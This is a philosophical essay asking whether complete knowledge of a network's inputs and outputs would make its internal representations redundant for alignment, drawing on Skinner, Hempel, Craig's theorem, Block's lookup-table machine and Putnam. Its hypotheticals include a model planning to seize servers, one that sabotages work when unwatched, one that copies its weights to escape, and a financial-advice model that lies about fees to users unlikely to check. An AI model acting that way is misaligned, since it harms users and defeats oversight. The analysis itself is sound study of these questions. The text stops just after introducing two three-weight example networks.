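# Whether complete knowledge of a network's inputs and outputs would make its internal representations redundant for alignment

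## The argument that complete knowledge of behavior would be enough

A complete input-output account of a neural network specifies what the network would output, or with what probability, for every input it could receive. People who work on AI alignment try to make AI systems do what people intend. They worry about systems that deceive their users, pursue goals nobody gave them, or hold back something they know, and these all seem to be failures of behavior. If they are, someone who had the complete account would learn nothing more about them by looking inside the network.

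Many researchers look inside neural networks. Their work may only substitute for behavioral knowledge that nobody happens to have, or it may reveal something that behavioral knowledge would never contain. In the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists debated much the same alternatives about rats, and philosophers of science debated them about electrons.

### Inputs, outputs and the numbers in between

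Most of this debate concerns language models, which work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An input is a sequence of tokens. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds numbers and applies a few simple nonlinear functions. These calculations use numbers called weights, which are set during training and stay the same across inputs in ordinary use. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations, and they change with the input. The network's output is a probability, for each token in the vocabulary, that it comes next. Software then picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, so a reply grows one token at a time.

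An internal representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information and affects the output. For example, a model has an internal representation of French if some combination of its activations is high when the text is in French and low otherwise, and changing that combination directly makes the model switch languages.

"Input" here means the whole context: the user's message, the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation, any documents, and results from tools such as web search. "Output" means everything the model writes, including the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. Reading that reasoning is still studying behavior, because studying the model's internals begins with its activations.

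It may seem that an account of single next tokens would miss whole replies. It doesn't, because a half-finished reply is itself part of the next input. For an input x and a reply made of tokens y₁ to yₘ,

P(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

Every factor on the right is a next-token probability listed in the account, so the account determines the probability of every essay, program or lie the model could write.

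### Table, program, searchable theory

The most literal complete account of a network's behavior is a table with one row per input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table of every 100-token prompt, the length of a short paragraph, would have 50,000¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. For prompts of 100,000 tokens, a length that current models handle, the count passes 10⁴⁶⁹'⁰⁰⁰. Nearly all of these inputs are gibberish, but nobody can discard them in advance, since an odd string may trigger a behavior that ordinary testing never reaches.

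A program that computes the output for any given input is far smaller than a table that lists every input with its output. A model's weights, together with the code that runs them, are such a program. At two bytes per weight, a model with seven billion weights fits into 14 gigabytes, which is enough to determine every row of the table.

So a company that has trained a model already has a complete account of its inputs and outputs, yet may still have no idea whether some input would lead the model to sabotage a user's code. The company's ignorance therefore can't be due to an incomplete account.

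A program that gives the model's output for any single input does not by itself answer questions about all inputs at once, such as whether any input makes the model write working malware or whether the model ever gives the wrong date on purpose. Someone would have to run the program on every input. With a complete table of inputs and outputs, one could at least scan the rows, but the table would be too large to fit in the universe. A searchable theory would answer these questions without checking each case, in the way that a short proof shows that no even number above two is prime.

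### The argument and what it takes for granted

The case for the sufficiency of behavior goes like this:

1. Hidden goals, deception and unreported knowledge do harm only through what a system outputs.
2. A fact about a system matters to alignment only so far as it bears on the harm the system could do.
3. A complete input-output account gives the output, or its probability, for every possible input.
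4. So a complete account leaves out nothing that matters to alignment, and facts about internal representations add nothing to it.

People who make the argument seldom state premise 2, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Premise 1 also requires a broad definition of output. For instance, if other software reacts to how long the network takes to respond, then response time must count as an output.

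Much of this argument is right. Suppose that two models, A and B, give the same safe output on every input, and that nobody will alter either of them. Suppose too that A's activations contain a plan to seize control of the company's servers, in whatever sense activations can contain a plan, and that B's contain nothing of the kind. By hypothesis, A's plan never reaches an output, even when the input includes convincing evidence that nobody is watching, a forged news report that the company has collapsed, or a date ten years away. A is therefore exactly as safe as B for as long as both run. "Every input" includes the situations in which nobody is testing the model, so a model that behaves well only under test fails the condition. Small probabilities also count. If a model produces a harmful reply once in a billion, and its users ask for a billion replies a day, it will produce on average about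 one harmful reply daily.

The argument takes three things for granted, though.

The argument holds only if the network stays unchanged. Developers keep training their models, adjust them for customers and build new models from old ones, and further training acts on the weights. Two networks that give the same output for every input can have different weights, so they might behave differently after the same further training.

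The argument requires that someone be able to judge the outputs. A row of the table contains text, and whether the text is harmful often depends on things that aren't in the row. The text might be a 2,000-line program with a flaw that a competent reviewer would miss, or a confident answer to a question that no human can check. This matters most for deception. If deceiving someone means causing them to believe something false for a purpose of one's own, comparing the text with the world may reveal the false belief, but it is much less clear that it would reveal the purpose. Some people would define deception without mentioning inner purposes, and whether they can is part of the dispute.

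The argument also requires that someone be able to obtain a complete account of the network's behavior and search it. The weights are such an account, but so far no one has been able to search them.

The word "redundant" also covers three different claims. Internal representations are redundant as fact if they add no further fact that matters to alignment once the complete account is fixed. They are redundant as evidence if nobody needs them to find out the relevant facts. They are redundant as explanation if nobody needs them to explain the behavior or to extend what is known of it to new cases. For example, a list of a chess program's move in every position fixes how it plays, and the values it assigns internally to queens and rooks add no move to the list. But someone who wonders whether it would ever give up its queen for a pawn may find out much sooner from the values than from the list.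 And someone who asks why it keeps trading knights for bishops wants the values, or something like them.

Given its assumptions, the numbered argument supports redundancy as fact but not the other two claims. Much of the trouble in this debate comes from failing to distinguish the three.

### Skinner's causal chain

Behaviorism was a program in psychology, one branch of which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explained human and animal behavior by physical stimuli, responses and histories of learning and reinforcement. B. F. Skinner, its best-known figure, did not deny that inner states exist, but he objected that they are "not relevant in a functional analysis", meaning an account of behavior as a function of outside conditions. In the same passage, on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's page *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 3*, he gave the example of thirst. Advice to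 make an animal thirsty so that it will drink is useful only if it includes how to make the animal thirsty, and then one can leave out thirst and say that an animal deprived of water drinks.

The argument treats behavior as the last of three links in a chain, after an outside event and an inner state. If the event determines the state by one law and the state determines the behavior by another, then the two laws combine into one that determines the behavior directly from the event. In symbols, if s = f(e) and b = g(s), then b = g(f(e)), and s does not appear on the right-hand side. Skinner thought psychologists could avoid some tiresome digressions by directly studying how behavior depends on outside events.

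Neural networks fit this description better than any animal does. Given the weights, the input determines the activations, and the activations determine the output probabilities. So a direct function from input to output exists, and that function is the complete input-output account.

A function from inputs to outputs can exist and still be easier to learn by assuming an inner state between them. Suppose that three things make a rat thirsty (no water, salty food, heat) and that thirst shows itself in three ways (drinking, pressing a lever for water, tolerating bitter water). An observer who ignores the inner state has nine separate connections to establish. One who assumes a single inner state has six, three from the causes to thirst and three from thirst to the behaviors. If a fourth cause of thirst is discovered, the second observer can see its effect on one behavior and predict the other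 two. These predictions fail if the assumption is wrong. But a single inner state is a definite hypothesis about how the rows of the input-output table are related, and it yields predictions while most of the table is still blank. Skinner himself allowed that independent information about the inner state would let one predict the behavior without knowing the animal's history, and he valued such information where it was available. He objected mainly to inner states that psychologists had inferred from the same behavior they then used those states to explain.

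### The theoretician's dilemma

In *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel (1958) applied arguments like Skinner's to science as a whole. He divided a science's vocabulary into observational and theoretical terms. Observational terms apply to things that people can check by looking, such as the reading of an instrument or the turn a rat takes. Theoretical terms, such as "electron" or "habit strength", purport to refer to things that nobody observes directly. Scientists use theoretical terms to infer some observations from others, and Hempel asked whether they could make the same inferences without those terms.

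His first example concerns floating bodies. The rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks in it is narrow, and it is also false, since some heavy woods sink and a hollow iron sphere of the right size floats. A much better law uses specific gravity, defined as weight divided by volume (s = w/v), which he treats for illustration as a hidden property. The law says that a solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is less than the liquid's. To predict whether a body will float, one measures the weight and volume of the body and of a sample of the liquid, then calculates and compares their specific gravities. A 300-gram block with a volume of 500 cubic centimeters has a specific gravity of 0.6 grams per cubic centimeter, and water has a specific gravity of 1, so the block floats.

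The law that uses the hidden property, specific gravity, accounts for the heavy wood and the hollow sphere, and it covers every solid and every liquid. But the same predictions can be made without mentioning specific gravity: a body floats if its weight divided by its volume is less than the liquid's weight divided by the liquid's volume.

The general form of this argument is a dilemma. If a theory's terms serve their purpose, they connect some observations with others, so a law that connects those observations directly could replace them. If they don't, they aren't needed. Either way, theoretical terms are unnecessary. Hempel set out this dilemma in order to find the fault in it.

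Networks differ from this case in one way, which is that anyone with the weights can print out an activation as a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) explains that Rudolf Carnap, whose work Hempel built on, distinguished two senses of "observable". Philosophers count only what people perceive with their unaided senses, while physicists also count magnitudes that they can measure fairly easily, such as temperature. Activations are observable by the physicist's standard. The claim that a certain pattern of activations represents the user's nationality, or a goal, is theoretical by either standard.

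### Rats that nobody has tested

Specific gravity can be eliminated easily because it has an explicit definition in terms of weight and volume. If "expects", "wants" and "intends to deceive" had definitions in terms of behavior, they could be eliminated too. Psychologists tried to supply such definitions. Hempel quotes one from 1946, in which Edward Tolman and two colleagues wrote that a rat expects food at a location L if, when it is hungry, finds the path it has learned to run blocked, and has other paths to choose from, one of which points directly to L, it runs down that one.

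Write C for the test conditions, E for the run toward L and Q for expecting food at L. The definition then looks like this:

Qx ≡ (Cx ⊃ Ex).

The problem is the horseshoe, the plain "if … then" of elementary logic, which is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. If nobody has put a rat on the blocked path, Cx is false for that rat, so the conditional is true and, by definition, the rat expects food at L. The same reasoning applies to any other location that has its own definition of this form, and to any other untested object, such as a brick.

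Carnap had identified this problem in the 1930s and proposed a repair, which he called a reduction sentence:

Cx ⊃ (Qx ≡ Ex).

One repair says only that, under test conditions, the rat expects food at L if and only if it runs toward L. It leaves open what the rat expects in other conditions, though sentences based on other tests may settle more cases later. This version no longer implies that bricks have expectations, but it defines "expects" only partially, so we can't replace the word everywhere it occurs. Another repair is to use a stronger conditional about what the rat would do under the test conditions as a matter of causal law. Hempel thought in 1958 that causal necessity was too unclear to rely on. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis later developed formal theories of "would" conditionals, and philosophers now use these conditionals with less hesitation.

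Alignment researchers run the same risk when they define their terms. Suppose a model is called treacherous if, when it has no overseers, it sabotages its work. Read as a material conditional, this definition makes every model that has always had overseers treacherous, and the matching definition of trustworthiness makes all of them trustworthy too. A complete account of a model's behavior therefore has to be a set of dispositions, which specify what the model would output in each circumstance, rather than a log of what it has output. Dispositions are easier to test in networks than in animals. A rat remembers the maze, so the first test affects the second, but anyone with a network's weights can reload the same network, give it any input and see what it would have done.

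In the 1950s Carnap added a point that bears more on goals than on expectations. A single case of C without E proves that a thing lacks the disposition to respond to C with E, but a single failed test isn't conclusive for a theoretical term such as "electric current". A compass needle turns when current flows in a nearby wire, but if the needle stays put, physicists don't conclude outright that there is no current, because something else, such as a magnetic storm, may have interfered. Goals look more like current than like dispositions, because an agent with a goal may fail to act on it when it is confused, is waiting, or has misjudged its chances.

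Hempel replied that this doesn't show that observational definitions of such terms are impossible. A definition can use only observable relations and still apply to cases that no finite set of observations would settle. For example, an object has the property M₁ if at least one other object is heavier. Finding one heavier object proves that it has M₁, but if the number of objects is unlimited, no finite list of lighter ones proves that it doesn't. An object has M₂ if there is another object that is farther from it than all the rest. If the number of objects is unlimited, finitely many observations can neither prove nor disprove that an object has M₂, because the definition combines "there is" with "for all".

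Claims about hidden behavior in a network often have these forms. "There is an input that makes the model write malware" has the form of M₁, since one example would prove it but only an exhaustive search could refute it. "There is a phrase that makes the model comply with every harmful request in which the phrase occurs" has the form of M₂. Hempel's domain was infinite and a network's set of inputs is finite, but 10⁴⁷⁰ inputs are still too many to test exhaustively. So a complete account of inputs and outputs can settle a question that no feasible behavioral test could, and internal representations are then redundant as fact but not as evidence.

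### Craig's theorem

In 1953 the logician William Craig published a theorem showing that theoretical terms can be eliminated even if they have only partial definitions, such as Carnap's. Such terms seem impossible to eliminate because they have no full definition to replace them with.

If a machine that ran forever could list all the consequences of a theory one after another, it could also list those that use only observational terms, by skipping any sentence with a theoretical term in it. These sentences, labeled F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, contain everything the theory implies about observable matters, but they still lack a proper set of axioms. Logicians want a mechanical procedure that can determine, for any given sentence and in finitely many steps, whether it is an axiom. The list doesn't provide one, because a sentence that hasn't appeared yet may appear later or never.

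Ketland's *Craig's Theorem* describes a simple trick that closes the gap. We replace each sentence on the list with a repetition of itself whose length records its place, so F(0) stays as it is, F(1) becomes "F(1) and F(1)", and F(2) becomes "F(2) and F(2) and F(2)". The new sentences have the same consequences as the old, but now we can recognize an axiom. To test a candidate, we count the repetitions and run the listing machine up to the place that the count indicates. The candidate is an axiom if and only if the sentence there matches the one being repeated. The resulting theory has no theoretical terms and exactly the observational consequences of the original.

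Theoretical terms are therefore dispensable for deducing observations from other observations, whether or not they can be defined. Hempel accepted this as a rigorous proof of the idea behind the dilemma, but he did not accept that science should act on it. Craig's method always produces infinitely many axioms, even where a few would do, and they simplify nothing because they include every observational consequence in some form. Ketland reports similar complaints from later philosophers. Hartry Field called the method "bizarre trickery" that fails to explain anything through a small number of principles. Bas van Fraassen objected to isolating a theory's observational content by sorting its vocabulary, and Hilary Putnam pointed out that even "red" applies to blood cells too small for anyone to see. Ketland adds that Craig's version is parasitic on the original theory, because generating the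 axioms requires that theory, including its claims about electrons. He considers the method's significance "primarily pedagogical".

A complete input-output account of a network closely resembles Craig's system, which has the form of a theory but is in substance a table that people fill in by using the theory it was supposed to replace. Anyone who writes out the network's table computes billions of activations for each row and then discards them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* makes the general point that something can be eliminable without being dispensable. Otherwise, Craig's theorem would make everything dispensable. A thing counts as dispensable only if the theory that remains without it is attractive.

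Another method, Frank Ramsey's, keeps the theory whole. It replaces every theoretical name with a variable, so that "white phosphorus ignites at 30°C" becomes "there is some property such that …". This also preserves all the observational consequences. Hempel thought it avoided hidden entities in name only, since it still asserts that they exist without naming them. Similarly, saying that a network has some state that these inputs produce and that leads to those outputs describes more than its behavior.

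### Inference from part of the evidence

Hempel's main reply to the dilemma was that theories support inductive inferences as well as deductions. In an inductive inference, the premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. He built a small example to show that Craig's method can remove a theory's support for such inferences.

The theory has seven sentences. Five give symptoms of white phosphorus: it smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, dissolves in vegetable oils, dissolves in ether, and burns the skin. The sixth states that its ignition temperature is 30°C. The seventh connects ignition temperature with something one can see, by stating that a thing with that ignition temperature bursts into flame when a thermometer in the surrounding air reads above 30°C.

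This theory implies nothing about observable matters alone. If no object were white phosphorus or had that ignition temperature, all seven sentences would be true whatever anyone observed. Craig's replacement for the theory is therefore empty. Yet a chemist who uses the theory and finds an object with all five symptoms will reasonably conclude that it is white phosphorus and predict that it will catch fire in warm air. Craig's replacement can't support this inference from observations to a prediction.

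If this works, the dilemma fails, because it assumes that theories serve only to connect observations deductively. Hempel reached that conclusion and added that theories also lose economy and the power to suggest new research when their theoretical terms are removed.

Philosophers disagree about whether the argument works. Israel Scheffler, Keith Lehrer and Raimo Tuomela later defended versions of Hempel's claim, while Herbert Bohnert, Clifford Hooker, Wolfgang Stegmüller and James Cornman argued against it. Part of the difficulty is the step from the symptoms to the phosphorus. One might justify this step by the principle that evidence supports any hypothesis that implies the evidence. Inferring the fire then requires a second principle, that evidence for a hypothesis is also evidence for whatever the hypothesis implies. But together these principles would let the symptoms support unrelated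 claims. For example, the hypothesis that the object has the five symptoms and it will rain in Lima tomorrow implies the symptoms, so the symptoms would support that hypothesis and therefore also the prediction of rain.

So the chemist must also be relying on other knowledge, presumably that few things other than white phosphorus have all five symptoms. But if that knowledge is added to the theory as an explicit sentence, the theory does have an observational consequence, that most objects with all five symptoms catch fire in air above 30°C. Craig's method will preserve this consequence, so the prediction can be made without mentioning phosphorus. Defenders of Hempel can answer that if nobody had ever heated such an object, people would have had grounds to believe this generalization only by reasoning about phosphorus. That seems right, but it changes the dispute from what a theory implies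 to how people come to believe it.

The 1985 Berkeley dissertation *Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism* rejects the inductive objection but still opposes replacing theories. It reviews ten accounts of explanation and argues that on every one of them, Craig's version of a theory may explain less than the original. Lutz records in *On Hempel on Hempel* that Hempel later called the picture of scientific theories he had used to frame the problem in his 1958 essay "misleading", though not strictly untenable.

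The inductive objection, whether or not it is sound, applies to networks only if the table of inputs and outputs is incomplete. The chemist needs the concept of white phosphorus to predict what the object will do because nobody has yet warmed it. If a complete list already recorded what the object does at every temperature, there would be nothing left to predict. Safety testers are in the chemist's position. They have seen the model's outputs on some millions of inputs and want to know about the others. A fact about the model's internals might help them predict those outputs, just as identifying white phosphorus by its smell lets the chemist predict that the object will catch fire when warmed. The loss of explanation is a different problem, since it would remain even if the table were complete. Ned Block, a later critic of behaviorism, argued this point with an imaginary machine that converses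 perfectly by looking up its replies.

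## Block's machine that answers from stored conversations

Hempel's chemist needed the concept of white phosphorus because some of the evidence was missing. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine with no such gap in the evidence, because it stores a reply to anything that anyone could type to it in an hour. Block argued that the machine converses as well as a person but has no intelligence. If he is right, two systems can match in everything they do or would do and still differ in whether they think, and perhaps in whether they deceive.

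### A definition of intelligence by behavior

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block looked for the best behavioral definition of intelligence based on this test. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

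Defining intelligence as passing the Turing test rules out an intelligent machine that fails for some irrelevant reason, so it is better to define it as a disposition to pass. But this definition still relies on judges, who are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words and swapping pronouns. It responds to "My father is afraid of everybody" with a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block reported that five of ten judges took a variant of ELIZA for a human at a 1991 contest in Boston, where he was a referee.

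So Block removed the judge. He supposed for the sake of argument that someone could define a "sensible" reply in purely behavioral terms, though he doubted it. He could then define conversational intelligence as the disposition to give a sensible sequence of verbal responses to any sequence of verbal stimuli, "whatever they may be". Under this definition, whether a system counts as intelligent doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right trick question. Like a complete input-output account, the definition covers what the system would say to every input, including those nobody will ever type.

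### How the machine finds its replies

There are only so many keys on a keyboard and only so many that a person can press in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block's programmers list them all, throw out those in which the second speaker fails to make sense, and record the rest on tape. The machine then works like this:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
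3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.

This continues until the hour is up. The search never fails, because the tape holds every conversation in which the second speaker makes sense, including those in which the first speaker types gibberish.

In another version, the programmers build a tree. They write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each thing the judge could say next, and so on. To keep the replies consistent, they imagine a particular person, such as Block's aunt, whose nephew has sat her down at the machine to answer silly questions. If the judge asks her to explain general relativity, she might tell him to ask her nephew, the professor.

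The tree is equivalent to a table with a row for each possible conversation so far, so the machine can appear to learn. A judge could teach it the rules of a card game he has just invented and then play against it. It would make legal moves because the programmers had foreseen that lesson, as they had every other. Only the machine's place in the tree would change, and Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

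If so, the machine meets the behavioral definition without being intelligent, and the definition is wrong. Block called his alternative psychologism, the doctrine that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. He admitted that he hadn't yet shown that two systems with identical behavior could differ in intelligence, because his machine's replies are sensible but need not match any actual person's. But the programmers could use a psychological or physiological theory of Block's aunt to work out exactly what she would type in response to each input. The machine would then give the same replies as the aunt throughout the hour, though only she would be thinking.

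Block claimed only that some ways of producing intelligent-seeming behavior rule out intelligence. He allowed that a system could be intelligent without processing information as humans do. He imagined Martians who write for our journals and whose movies we enjoy, but whose psychology works quite differently from ours, and he thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He couldn't say what "richness" of processing intelligence requires, but he thought he didn't need to, because one can reject a definition of life that implies paper clips are alive without having a better definition.

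### The size of the tape and the wit of the programmers

Block answered the objection that no such machine could exist by arguing that it needs only to be logically possible. He considered an estimate on which an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, each drawn from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, so the machine would have to store (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. Logical possibility is enough, he argued, because the behaviorist makes a claim about what intelligence is. If being a bachelor is being an unmarried man, there are no married bachelors even in a universe with different physics. Likewise, if intelligence is the ability to converse sensibly, no universe contains an unintelligent thing with that ability. Block added that if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tape might fit inside a head.

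That seems a good reply to someone who defines intelligence by behavior, but it has little force against someone who treats behavior as evidence of intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* interprets Turing as claiming only that a machine's conversation gives us good grounds to suppose it is intelligent. For that purpose the size of the tape matters a great deal. Stuart Shieber, in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), reported a calculation from the physical limits on storing and transmitting information, showing that a memorizing machine could pass a Turing test of no more than a few seconds. So if a real machine converses sensibly for an hour on whatever topics the judge chooses, we can conclude from its behavior and these physical limits, without opening it, that it isn't working from a list of memorized conversations.

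The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answered that Dennett was conceding Block's point, because this definition places a condition on internal processing.

Another objection is that any machine would owe its intelligence to its programmers, so Block's argument would rule out intelligence in every machine. Block replied that programmers could give a machine general methods of learning and problem-solving, and what it then worked out would be its own, just as our intelligence is ours although our parents produced it. But if the string-searching machine makes a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun as a reply to that same conversation. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once and looks like a genius until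 someone notices that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

The programmers are not essential to Block's argument, though. In a footnote, he says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come about by a cosmic accident. He considers it unintelligent because its processing is so elementary.

### Ben-Yami's reply

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agreed that the machine lacks intelligence but argued that this is due to its linguistic behavior, not its processing. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Turing tests, Chinese rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian vagueness and Descartes*, he explained that we know the machine is unintelligent because it can only reproduce answers that people gave it in advance. If they had given it stupid answers, it would answer stupidly. The judge goes wrong because he doesn't know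 that what the machine can say is limited in this way, so according to Ben-Yami the example supports a version of behaviorism.

Whether Ben-Yami's argument works depends on what counts as behavior. It relies on the fact that the machine would have answered stupidly if someone had put other strings on the tape. Nothing the judge could type would reveal this, and because changing the tape is not an input to the machine, a complete input-output account would leave it out. Besides, Block's aunt would also answer stupidly if someone had rewired her brain. Explaining why this doesn't count against her, while the tape does count against the machine, apparently requires describing what brains and tapes do, which would be psychologism again.

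Ben-Yami can avoid this problem because he doesn't hold that only behavior counts. He told Marshall that the criteria for what someone thinks relate to whatever is public or can become public, and that behavior is only part of this. How the programmers filled the tape could become public. But if he relies on that, he too judges the machine by something that a complete account of its inputs and outputs leaves out.

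### Ice cream and Spartans

Before introducing his machine, Block reviewed two older objections to behaviorism. They were mainly about desire and pain, and they are more directly relevant to deception than the machine is.

One objection to behaviorism comes from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Suppose a behaviorist defines wanting an ice cream cone as being disposed to grasp one when offered it. A person who wants ice cream will grasp the cone only if she knows what it is and doesn't suspect, for example, that someone has filled it with axle grease as a joke. She must also have no stronger conflicting desire, such as to avoid owing a favor. A desire produces a given behavior only in combination with other beliefs and desires, so a behavioral definition has to mention these as well.

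Definitions in AI alignment have the same difficulty. Suppose we define a model as wanting to escape if it copies its weights to an outside server whenever it can. A model that wants to escape might not copy them because it suspects a trap or expects a better chance later, while one without that desire might copy them because it thinks the server is an ordinary backup.

One can try to define all the mental states at once with Frank Ramsey's method, by saying that there are states that jointly connect these inputs with those outputs. In *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, Schlosser (2020) argues that behaviorists can use this solution too, if they may refer to the causal bases of dispositions, meaning whatever in the system makes the dispositions hold. Hempel's complaint about Ramsey's method applies here, because anyone who uses such a definition still asserts that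 the hidden states exist.

The other objection is about perfect actors. *Brains and Behavior* (Putnam, 1965) describes "super-spartans", who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone but have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat. They report their agonies in pleasant, well-modulated voices. After millions of years their children are born with the same convictions, so nobody in the community shows natural pain behavior at any age. Putnam thought it absurd to say that such people couldn't feel pain. He compared pain to polio, which doctors first identified by its symptoms. Once they found the virus, they could say that a patient with all the symptoms didn't have polio. The word had meant whatever normally causes the symptoms, and a cause, as Putnam put it, is not a logical construction out of its effects.

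Putnam's "super-super-spartans" go further and never even mention pain, which raises the question of how anybody could know they feel it. According to a commentary, *brains and behavior* (2002), Putnam answered by imagining that scientists learn to decode waves from brains, so the evidence would be entirely internal. Block adds the opposite case, people who feel no pain but pretend perfectly that they do.

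Behaviorists have a reasonable answer to some of this. *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* points out that most of them never claimed that everyone in pain moans, only that being in one state of mind rather than another makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave. Putnam imagines a speech that converts a super-spartan to our way of life, after which he begins to wince and reports that his pains are no worse than before. A complete account of a super-spartan's dispositions would include how he would respond to that speech, and this might well distinguish him from someone who feels nothing.

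The perfect-actor objection is therefore a problem for a complete account only if no input would end the act. An article from the Royal Institute of Philosophy contains an objection to the related case of beings that behave like us without any experience. It is that someone who kept up an act in everything would no longer be acting and would simply be living that way. This is hard to accept about pain, because pain hurts whether or not anyone finds out. It is more plausible about a goal that never affects any output, like the plan to seize the company's servers in the earlier example of two equally safe models.

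### Dispositions and capacities

Block noticed that these objections show less about intelligence than about pain. They show that a system can be intelligent without being disposed to act intelligently, for instance because it is paralyzed or believes that acting intelligently isn't in its interest. But they leave open whether a system could act intelligently without being intelligent, and it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could pretend that well. Block devised his machine as an example of such a system.

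He also strengthened the definition by replacing "disposition" with "capacity". To a first approximation, a disposition is a set of conditionals about inputs and outputs:

If input i₁ occurs, the system gives output o₁.

The conditionals for a capacity also mention internal states:

If the system is in state sₐ and input iₐ occurs, it gives output oₐ.

A brilliant woman who always plays stupid is not disposed to converse intelligently, but she has the capacity to, because she would do so if her motives were different. Block was happy to let the behaviorist define intelligence as this capacity, even though the definition refers to internal states such as motives. His machine has the capacity too, so it is a counterexample to this broader definition as well.

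When a network runs with fixed weights, the input determines its activations. Any internal state therefore either arises from some input, in which case the complete account already covers it, or arises only if someone changes the weights or activations. So the complete account contains all of the network's dispositions but may leave out some of its capacities. Suppose one model has the capacity to write malware but refuses on every possible input, and another lacks that capacity but gives the same refusals, so that their input-output tables are identical. A criminal who obtained the weights and trained the refusals away would get malware from the first model far sooner. This difference can't hurt anyone as long as nobody changes either model, but a company deciding whether to publish the weights would want to know about it.

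### Whether a table can deceive

Suppose a model gives advice on savings, and one fund pays the model's developer a commission. To sell that fund, the model understates its fees when a user seems unlikely to check, but gives the true figure when a user mentions an accountant. Now suppose we copy the model's output for every possible input into a table. Where the model's replies vary by chance, the table stores their probabilities and a random number generator picks the reply.

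A user who consults the table reads the same false figure and comes to believe it. If deceiving means causing a false belief for an end of one's own, the table deceives the user only if it has ends. Block wrote that his machine has no mental states, so if having an end is a mental state, the table has no ends and doesn't deceive anyone. This slightly extends Block's argument, which was about intelligence. The false figure was the savings model's lie, just as the pun was the programmer's joke. When we say that a forged will deceived the heirs, we mean that the forger did. If the table had come about by accident, the user would hold a false belief although nobody had lied. The program in Boston similarly led five judges to believe that they were talking to a human, though it had no wish to convince them.

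One could instead define deception by a pattern in the outputs. A system would deceive if it made false statements mostly where they served some result, made fewer of them when the listener could check, and changed its story when the listener grew doubtful. The table's rows contain this whole pattern, so the table would deceive exactly as much as the model does. The definition also handles many ordinary cases correctly. For example, it doesn't count an adviser who is honestly mistaken about a fund's fees as deceptive, because he will give accountants the same wrong figure and will correct it when someone shows him the prospectus. Block's argument gives us reason to think that this definition misses part of what we mean by deception, just as the conversational definition misses part of what we mean by intelligence, but it doesn't show that the pattern is harmless.

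The user has no reason to prefer the table, since she pays the same fees either way. In his later essay, Block distinguished practical purposes from the purpose of clarifying a concept. If we want to know whether a machine is good at diagnosing pneumonia, we should watch it diagnose pneumonia, and it doesn't matter whether it does so as a person would. Likewise, whether the table really deceives the user may matter for deciding whom to blame, but it doesn't change how much of her savings she loses.

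So Block's argument is evidence that a complete account of behavior can leave out whether a system deceives. Whether such an account also leaves out something about harm depends on what people do with the system next. Suppose the developer finds one false figure and corrects it. In the table, this repairs a single row. Training the model on the correct figure may also change its answers about other funds, making them honest or just making the deception harder to detect. Or suppose a regulator has seen a few hundred of the replies and wants to predict the rest. If she knows that the model is trying to sell the fund, she can guess what it will tell a widow who has no accountant. The table's workings won't help her predict its replies. She could make the same guess about the table only if she knew which model had filled it in, and if its contents had arisen by accident, she would have no such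 basis.

A table like this couldn't exist, but Block also described imitators that don't need such an enormous memory. One is a robot that contains a theory of your psychology and works out what you would say. In his illustration, a tiny person inside the robot reads only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, describing your mind. When someone asks the robot for its favorite philosopher, the person deduces that you would make the sound "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it, without understanding the question or the answer. Block doubted that the robot thinks your thoughts, but he said he had only sketched this part of his case.

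A program might imitate the savings model by calculating what the model would say and printing it. Such a program would have to keep track of what the user believes and which answers sell the fund, at least as facts about the model it is imitating. Its users would lose as much money as the model's users, but it is much harder than with the table to say whether the program has the model's purpose or only a description of it.

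## Networks that give the same outputs but compute them differently

Block's table and the savings model it copied would stop giving the same outputs once the developer corrected a false figure in both, because repairing one row of the table has a different effect from retraining the model. The table could never exist, but ordinary networks can differ in the same way, and the smallest example has only three weights.

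### One training step

Network A multiplies its input x by a weight of 1. Network B multiplies x by a weight of 0.5 to get a hidden activation, then multiplies that activation by a weight of 2. Both networks output x for every input x, so their complete input-output accounts are identical.

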